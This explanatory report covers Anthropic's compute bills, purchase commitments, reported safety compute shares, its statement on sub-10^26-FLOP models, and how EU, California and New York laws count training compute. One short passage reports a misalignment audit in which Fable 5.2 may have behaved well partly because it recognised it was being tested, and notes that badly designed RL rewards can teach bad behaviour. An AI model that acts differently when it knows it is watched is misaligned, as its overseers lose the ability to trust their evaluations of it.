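The 2024 and 2025 figures for cloud spending come from press reports, while the last row comes from the filing, so the categories may not match exactly.

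An annual rate also differs from a year's spending. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will spend about $29 billion in 2026, well below the $40 billion annual rate. OpenAI forecast $50 billion for the same year, so Anthropic has been growing faster from a smaller base.

You's growth rate covers inference as well as research. It also measures dollars, so FLOPs may have grown at a different rate.

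### Purchase commitments

The largest figures in the coverage of Anthropic's filing are for its commitments to buy compute in future years, and they grew with each version. The draft that Parekh describes had a possible total of $750 billion. Mowshowitz puts the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, and the November amendment raised the figure to $895.4 billion.

Reports also differ on what the last amount covers. Rijo calls all of it compute commitments, while Rubio-Licht reports that a "large majority" is for infrastructure, so some of it may be for other purchases.

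A commitment is a promise to pay for something later. If Anthropic signs a ten-year contract for $100 billion, its commitments rise by $100 billion that day, but its compute expense doesn't change until it starts using the chips. As it uses them, part of the amount moves from commitments to expenses each year. Adding commitments and expenses for the same contract would count part of it twice.

According to Rubio-Licht, about $448 billion of the total falls due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the four and a quarter years from October 2026, that is $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times the third quarter's annual rate. The other half falls due after 2030. These figures don't measure how much Anthropic spent on computing in 2026, and the company can decide when the chips arrive whether to use any of the computing for customers or for research.

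The draft's total also included agreements that Anthropic hadn't yet made. Parekh lists these amounts by supplier:

| Supplier | Amount in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion |
| Broadcom, for TPUs | Over $160 billion |
| Agreements still in negotiation | Up to $150 billion |

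Other cloud companies account for the remainder. Without the agreements in negotiation, the total was about $600 billion.

The list may mix two kinds of cost. Payments to cloud companies are rent, while the Broadcom item is for chips. If Anthropic buys those chips, it will have to pay separately for the power and space to run them, so a dollar committed to chips may buy a different amount of computing from a dollar committed to cloud rental.

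Commitments can still help with forecasting if the company can pay. Anthropic warned investors that customers pay mainly for what they use and that long-term contracts cover little of its revenue. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it has spent little of its investors' money. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, another analysis for Epoch AI, Hutcheson uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

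### Anthropic's compute shares

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing the pace of AI development. Days later, on 17 September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures that developers could report to the public: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how a developer allocates its compute.

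Anthropic says it included compute in its metrics because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips use electricity and log the jobs they run, and an outsider can check such records more easily than the quality of a research idea. Changes in allocation would also show whether a developer had really moved resources from one kind of work to another.

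Anthropic reported two shares for 13–20 July 2026. Accounts of the post agree on the first and disagree on what the second means:

| Share | EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* | Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | Safety work, as a share of AI R&D compute | The same |
| 12% | AI-led work, as a share of AI R&D compute | Safety work, as a share of AI-led R&D compute |

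EconoTimes interprets the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-led work. Park's article, a Korean summary for a community of software developers, interprets it to mean that AI-led research devoted twice as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic's research did overall.

Both are plausible. By a separate Anthropic measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August. AI-led projects could easily make up 26% of the work but only 12% of the compute, since people would still direct the largest training runs. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require knowing the share they use.

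Park's reading fits the purpose of the measure as he describes it, which is to show how much compute goes to safety research. It also implies a limit that someone could check. If safety was 12% of AI-led compute but only 6% of all R&D compute, AI-led work can't have used more than half of R&D compute, because its safety research alone would then have exceeded the 6%. If AI-led work used 26% of the compute, in line with its share of the work, its safety research would be 3.1% of all R&D compute. Safety research in projects that people led would make up the other 2.9%, which is under 4% of the compute those projects used.

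Neither share separates final training runs from experiments, or RL from pretraining. If the 6% for safety is correct, the other 94% covers everything from small tests of new ideas to the final run of the next Claude model. The safety share can therefore change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. For example, if safety takes 6 units of compute, a final run takes 40 and other research takes 54, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 10% when the run ends and its chips start serving customers.

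A week is a short time to measure because, although final runs last for months, long RL runs, tests before a release and urgent experiments can change how compute is divided from one week to the next. Anthropic presented the figures as a snapshot and expected them to shift if developers agreed to slow down.

EconoTimes doesn't give a unit for the shares. Chip-hours would be easiest to collect from job records, but Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so it would have to weight the hours by price or speed. Safety research that consists mostly of running finished models and studying their answers would probably have low utilisation, so it could account for 6% of chip-hours but well under 6% of FLOPs.

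Park argues that to check the shares, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone to repeat the classification on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. They would monitor the shares along with other measures.

### Combining the shares with the accounts

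Multiplying Anthropic's percentages by the dollars in its accounts may give misleading results. The compute bill for the third quarter averaged $750 million a week. If two-thirds of that was for R&D, the research bill was $500 million a week, and safety's 6% share of it was $30 million a week.

The result is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two-thirds figure comes from the journalists' estimate for the whole first half of the year. The week was also near the start of a quarter in which spending was rising fast, and Anthropic may have bought much of the expensive short-term capacity later. If the total bill that week was $500 million, the same calculation gives $20 million.

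The denominators also differ, because the 6% is a share of AI R&D compute, while the $9.863 billion includes serving customers. On the same assumption about R&D, safety research would be about 4% of all Anthropic's compute. This could understate the share used for safety work if some of that work isn't research. For example, developers run programs that check customers' conversations for signs of misuse. The accounts might count these as a cost of serving customers, which might leave them out of both the safety share and the R&D total.

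Idle chips also complicate the shares. Anthropic pays for the hours in which a chip has no job, but sorting jobs into categories doesn't show how to count those hours. If a tenth of the research capacity was idle and Anthropic left it out of the denominator, safety's 6% would be 5.4% of the research capacity that the company paid for.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a disclosure whose categories would remove some of these doubts. It would cover all of a company's compute and separate serving customers, checking for misuse, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle time. It would also show how much of the compute used to serve customers produces text that the company later trains on. Anthropic could record the cost of producing such text as a cost of revenue, even though the text is later used as training data.

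Dean and Larsen might define safety research more strictly than Anthropic does. They would count a project as capabilities research if it improved what models can do at all, even if it also made them safer. Anthropic could therefore class work on getting a model to follow instructions reliably as safety research, while Dean and Larsen would class it as capabilities research. Their categories wouldn't show the final training run's share of compute either, because capabilities research includes experiments, data generation and the training of new models.

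### Epoch AI's estimate of capacity

Outsiders can also estimate Anthropic's compute from the chips it uses. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users data covers five leading developers and counts the capacity each one uses, whoever owns it. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses, so an estimate based on ownership would assign nearly all of it to other companies. Epoch AI's totals include research, training and inference.

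The unit is the H100 equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The unit lets readers add up different chips, but it doesn't measure how busy they are or how fast they exchange data.

For the end of 2024, Epoch AI worked from money to chips. From the growth in reported cloud spending between 2024 and 2025, it estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. It assumed a price of $1.95 for an hour of one H100 equivalent:

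$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100 equivalents

The published estimate is 209,000, with a 90% range of 145,000–298,000. The price is below the usual rent for an H100 because large customers get discounts and Google's and Amazon's chips tend to be cheaper.

Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 mainly on electricity. OpenAI had told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. A company's description of a rival isn't an ideal source, and Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumed that slightly more than half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to chips that provide about 977. The middle values give roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

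Evidence from individual sites makes this total plausible. Epoch AI estimates that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100 equivalents. A second campus, in Mississippi, may have added about 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of NVIDIA and Google chips.

The compute bill in the filing provides another check. It was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, or $2.06 million an hour. If Anthropic had 1.2 million H100 equivalents throughout, it paid about $1.70 an hour for each. It was probably adding chips, so the average price would have been lower. That puts the price near the bottom of the $1.50–2.50 range that Epoch AI used for 2024, or below it. The two sources are compatible if Anthropic's many Trainium and Google chips were cheap, but an overestimate of its capacity would also make the calculated price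 low.

Two developers can differ much more in spending than in capacity. In 2025, Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, when it would have had little effect on annual spending. Its chips may have been cheaper or less power-efficient. The two companies may also have counted different things.

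Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total. It made up about 10% of that total in 2025. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from similar sales through Microsoft and didn't pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves that compute out. Including or excluding such sales could change the estimate of a developer's compute by about 10–25%.

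Epoch AI's capacity figures describe what the chips could do, so estimating how much computation they actually perform requires a utilisation rate measured against the 8-bit peak. At 15%, which corresponds to 30% of the 16-bit peak on an H100, 1.2 million H100 equivalents would take just over three days to perform 10^26 FLOPs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer FLOPs than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

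## Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOPs

Anthropic's accounts give its spending on compute but not how much computation went into any one model. On 4 December 2026, two of the company's co-founders disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. A run of that size would cost a few hundred million dollars, a small part of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in half a year. But the statement is compatible with much larger runs for the company's biggest models.

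### What Anthropic said

The figure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, repeated it on X the same day and said that people often overestimate the compute used for Claude. Both worked on the 2020 paper that introduced the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

McCandlish referred to "most of the Claude models we released this year" and said these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs.

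The word "released" excludes models Anthropic uses only internally. Kaplan's charts show three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is Anthropic's strongest, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the post.

A small model counts as much as a large one toward "most". Kaplan compares four recent models whose pretrained bases increase in size from Haiku 5.5 through Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's statement would be true of these four even if Fable 5.2 had used 10^27 FLOPs, as long as the other three each used under 10^26.

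Similarly, the remark about the frontier means only that some models that used under 10^26 FLOPs advanced capabilities when they came out. They may not be the strongest Claude models today.

### What the count includes

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified on X that the figure covers post-training and RL. This matters because RL can now take at least as much compute as pretraining. The reported clarification doesn't address generated data, discarded rollouts or distillation from larger models.

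Counting discarded rollouts would matter only for models near the limit. Suppose Anthropic counts 9 × 10^25 FLOPs for a model, half of them in RL, and leaves out rollouts it never trained on. If it discarded half of the tokens it generated, including the discarded tokens would raise the RL part by a quarter and the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

Distillation could make a much larger difference. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters trains on 50 trillion tokens, and a larger model with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of them. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 FLOPs to train, the total depends heavily on what Anthropic includes:

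| What the count includes | FLOPs |
| --- | --- |
| Training the smaller model | 6 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus writing the 5 trillion tokens | 7 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus training the larger model | 3.7 × 10^26 |

In another form of distillation, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's predictions for every token, so the larger model has to process all 50 trillion tokens. This uses another 10^26 FLOPs, more than the smaller model's own training uses.

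These numbers are invented, but Anthropic may well train models this way. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from hardware and prices, suggested in the same thread that Opus 4.8 may have learned from the larger Mythos 5 during extra pretraining.

Kaplan mentioned experiments, synthetic data and RL as reasons why developers still need a lot of compute. This is weak evidence that Anthropic treated synthetic data as separate from the training run and left it out of the count, because the list also includes RL, which McCandlish says is part of the count.

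The number of models under 10^26 FLOPs also depends on how Anthropic counts models that share a base. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss (a measure of prediction error), and Fable 5.1's is only slightly lower. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining. If Anthropic counted only the extra training for each update, many more releases would fall below 10^26 FLOPs. The compute "used to train a model" would normally include its base, but it's unclear from the reported statements whether Anthropic included it.

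### Why Anthropic gave a FLOP figure

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 22 November, Pachocki had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Developers measure pretraining loss before any RL, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan published the same measure for Claude, along with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A selection shows how the two can diverge:

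| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured them on different text. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

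Kaplan considers loss useful for research but has three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't capture what RL adds, as the table shows for o3. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. And a limit on pretraining alone might lead developers to put smaller models through more intensive RL, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour.

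To support the last objection, Kaplan gave scores from an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, although all four models went through post-training in the same period. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

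The FLOP figure supports Kaplan's argument that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute reflects a model's capability much less well than pretraining loss does. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who similarly said of OpenAI's proposal that loss was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

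Anthropic chose 10^26 FLOPs because several AI laws use that number as a threshold. Developers usually keep such figures secret. McCandlish accepted that publishing this one would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data.

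### Two readings and the earlier estimates

On LessWrong, backslashN took the statement to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26 FLOPs. That would be bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need too little compute for monitors to notice. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that algorithmic advances are easier to find.

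Nesov pointed out that the statement is about most released models, not most frontier models. It is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOPs, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than that, and possibly Opus 5 did too.

Nesov's reading fits the wording better. It also fits another of Kaplan's remarks, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOPs. If every recent Mythos and Fable model had used less than that, Kaplan could have made the stronger claim that Anthropic was already doing so.

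Opus 5.5's training compute would be the most informative to know. The model scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index in September, above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1 a month earlier. If it used less than 10^26 FLOPs, that was enough to train a model near the top of Anthropic's range in autumn 2026. If it used more, McCandlish may have been referring to older frontier models.

The statement did lead Nesov to revise his estimate for the Opus 4 models. The parameter formula reproduces both versions:

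| | Before the statement | After the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The new estimate has half as many chips but a quarter of the FLOPs, because an H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit format as in 8-bit.

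Nesov had also matched the model's size to reports of Anthropic's profit margins, so he couldn't just make the model smaller. A smaller model costs less to run, which would imply higher margins than the reports suggested. To make the numbers fit, he assumed that the chips serving customers reached about 40% efficiency instead of 60–70%. The revised figures are still guesses, and Anthropic's statement supports them only if the Opus 4 models are among those that used under 10^26 FLOPs.

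Estimates for Mythos were higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that training took around 10^27 FLOPs. The analysis notes that Epoch AI's long-term trend for training compute also predicts roughly 10^27.

Anthropic had enough chips to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. On Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity at the end of 2025, a quarter of its chips could have performed 10^27 FLOPs in a little over four months at 30% of their 16-bit peak. But a developer's chip supply shows only how much compute it could have used for a run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took about 10–23% of R&D compute spending, so an estimate that assumes a company's largest run uses a big share of its chips can be far too high.

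Greenblatt's figure could still be right, because one Mythos run of 10^27 FLOPs wouldn't contradict a statement about most models.

### What 10^26 FLOPs would cost

Performing 10^26 FLOPs on H100s at 35% of their 16-bit peak takes about 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 each. At 10% utilisation, it takes 281 million chip-hours and costs $560 million.

The first figure suits a run that is mostly pretraining, since Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 achieved 35% utilisation. The second is closer to a run that is mostly RL. If half of the FLOPs went to pretraining at 35% and half to RL at the 14% from the earlier worked example, the cost would be about $280 million.

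Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, if journalists' estimates of the cost of serving customers are right. A single run of 10^26 FLOPs would be about 3–9% of that. Other assumptions widen the range:

| Assumptions for 10^26 FLOPs | Cost | R&D compute in half a year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% utilisation, $2 an hour | $160 million | $6 billion | 3% |
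| Half pretraining, half RL, $2 an hour | $280 million | $6 billion | 5% |
| 10% utilisation, $2 an hour | $560 million | $6 billion | 9% |
| 35% of the 8-bit peak, $2 an hour | $80 million | $6 billion | 1% |
| 10% utilisation, $3.53 an hour | $990 million | $4.5 billion | 22% |

The last row assumes that utilisation was low, that Anthropic paid the median advertised H100 price from October, and that half of its compute bill went to serving customers. Anthropic probably paid less than the advertised price, since large customers get discounts.

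Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so the H100 is only a stand-in. A chip's cost per FLOP is its hourly price divided by the number of FLOPs it performs in that hour. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. If it rented for $1 an hour (an invented price), matching an H100's speed would cost $1.50 an hour, and a run of 10^26 FLOPs at 35% utilisation would cost $120 million. A chip that was cheap to rent could still cost more per FLOP than an H100 if it were hard to use efficiently.

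The comparison also depends on timing, because Anthropic paid for models released early in 2026 largely from its 2025 budget. It spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so one run costing $160–560 million would be 4–14% of that.

Under all of these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOPs costs less than a quarter of what Anthropic spends on R&D compute in six months, and probably less than a tenth. Anthropic could therefore spend billions on R&D compute while training most of its models with under 10^26 FLOPs.

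The calculation doesn't give the share of all final runs combined. Ten runs at the limit would cost between $1.6 billion and $5.6 billion, or 27–94% of the $6 billion. Many models used considerably less than the limit and some may share a base, which would lower the total, but a few large runs could raise it. Outsiders would need a FLOP count for each model to estimate the final-run share as Denain and Wu did for other companies.

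The budget also doesn't show whether Mythos took 10^27 FLOPs. At 35% utilisation, a run of that size would cost $1.6 billion, which Anthropic could have afforded, especially if the run was spread over several quarters. At 10%, it would cost $5.6 billion, more than the company's entire R&D compute spending in 2025. The higher estimate is therefore plausible only if utilisation was reasonably high or the chips cost much less than $2 an hour.

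### Why equal FLOPs don't produce equal models

Better model designs, training methods and data can produce a more capable model with the same amount of arithmetic. Researchers often express the improvement as a multiplier:

effective compute = FLOPs × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the number of FLOPs an older recipe would need for the same result, divided by the number the new recipe needs. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026, after Fable 5 was pretrained, have a multiplier of about three. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, as he supposes, Anthropic could now make an equally good model with 10^26, though a model as good as Fable 5.2 would still take more.

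Even if Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 FLOPs, better methods could soon bring the compute needed for models of the same quality below that threshold. The two readings of Anthropic's statement therefore differ less than they seem to.

For an example with published numbers, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's own models with open ones. Magic, which is developing coding agents, trained models at several sizes, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs. It measured how well each predicted text that was not in its training data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve shows how many FLOPs Magic's recipe needs to match another developer's model. Dividing that model's training FLOPs by this number gives the multiplier:

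| Test text | Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 35 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127 | 15 |

Magic matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the FLOPs, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, and that model predicted the test texts better than any open base model Magic tested.

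The multiplier depends heavily on the test, probably because developers train on different mixtures of text. On mathematics, Magic's advantage over DeepSeek is more than eight times its advantage over NVIDIA, while on code the two advantages are nearly equal. The comparison covers only text prediction by base models, and post-training could widen or narrow the gap between the finished models.

A multiplier can also change with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOPs but four times as efficient at 10^25. A multiplier measured on small models may therefore underestimate the gain at 10^26 FLOPs, and other techniques might stop helping at that size.

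RL can change the ranking of models even when their base models come from the same company. By the estimates discussed earlier, GPT-4.5 took roughly 2.0–3.3 × 10^26 FLOPs. If o3 started from GPT-4o, as their nearly identical losses suggest, then o3 took at most about 6.5 × 10^25 by the same estimates, less than a third as much. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOPs would therefore have allowed o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index.

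Outsiders can't quantify Anthropic's own multiplier. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying this material could speed up other developers. Kaplan's post gives the loss for successive Claude models but only a ceiling on the FLOPs for most of this year's releases. Without a FLOP count for each model, readers can't tell how much of Claude's improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

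## What laws count as training compute, and proposals to publish it

A law that applies above a certain number of FLOPs needs to define "training compute", though an announcement can leave the term's scope vague. The European Union, California and New York have each written a different definition, so a developer close to a threshold has to check what each law counts.

### The laws in force in December 2026

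The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended the act in 2026, but the delays described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) apply to high-risk AI systems, which come under separate rules.

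California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law takes effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the changes in March 2026.

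Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In December, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still described a federal standard as only a possibility.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed definition of training compute. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

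Developers generally have to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for fine-tuning, RL and generating private training data, including data they later discard. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, discarded RL rollouts should count too.

Developers can leave out:

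- experiments that only teach the researchers something, including failed attempts to generate data
- tests of the model's abilities and safety
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation
- training helper models, such as a reward model that scores rollouts
- repeating calculations to save memory

An abandoned training run is probably exempt for the same reason as a failed experiment, unless the developer starts the next run from its parameters. The guidelines exempt training a reward model but don't specify whether running it counts, though the general rule suggests it does.

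The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model. An update's total training compute therefore includes the compute used for the base model and all earlier updates.

The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company has to estimate total training compute before pretraining and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOPs. The notification gives the number of FLOPs to two significant figures and explains how the company estimated it. The public doesn't see the notification.

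A developer whose model passes the threshold can still contest its classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The EU's estimation rules

Developers can count FLOPs from the hardware or from the model's design. They may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but they must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, so training in 8 bits instead of 16 may take fewer chip-hours but doesn't reduce the legal total.

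With the hardware method, a developer that changes the number of chips during training calculates the compute for each period separately. Repeated calculations don't count towards the total, so the right utilisation rate is model FLOP utilisation (MFU) rather than hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes them.

One of the Commission's examples depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and for this lower threshold developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. An image model trained with 200,000 A100 chip-hours used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, assuming 50% utilisation. At 35%, the total would be 7.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

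For the other method, the Commission gives the usual parameter formula for large dense models. In a footnote, it says that attention is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This can't be right, because a model with a billion parameters would meet that condition even with inputs of a million tokens, where attention can take more compute than the rest of the model. The Commission probably meant the model's width, for which the condition makes sense.

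### What California and New York count

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications. New York's amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition.

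Neither definition mentions synthetic data, discarded runs or experiments. Computing "for" reinforcement learning naturally includes generating rollouts, since RL can't work without them. Earlier experiments are harder to fit into the wording, and it could be read as either including or excluding synthetic data.

| | EU | California, and New York from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
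| Fine-tuning and RL | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs | Probably exempt | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Who has to count | Whoever puts the model on the EU market | Whoever trains the model |
| Who receives the number | The Commission | Nobody, by default |

Both states' laws cover models still in training, so a company has to know as soon as it starts training whether it will pass the threshold. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities.

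Neither state requires a developer to publish the number of FLOPs. The report that must accompany a new frontier model gives details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. In New York, they must also file with a new state office a statement of their ownership and contacts. The office can require further information, so it could in principle ask for FLOP counts.

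According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's law originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. A 2025 draft from the New York State Senate priced the compute at the average published US cloud rate when training began. This would have made companies' figures easier to compare, although large developers usually pay less than published prices. The draft also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if they had similar capabilities, even when their own training took far fewer FLOPs.

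The governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test.

### One model under each definition

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. In RL, the model generates 25 trillion tokens and trains on 10 trillion of them. Another model, with a trillion active parameters, generates 6 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, some of which goes into pretraining. The developer also uses 3 × 10^25 FLOPs on failed experiments.

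| Activity | Calculation | FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 60 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| RL updates | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| RL rollouts | 2 × 200 billion × 25 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 1 trillion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Failed experiments | Assumed | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The total depends on which of these activities count:

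| What counts | Total FLOPs | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining and RL updates | 8.4 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus rollouts | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus failed experiments | 1.36 × 10^26 | Yes |

The EU's definition gives 1.06 × 10^26 FLOPs. All of these counts are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

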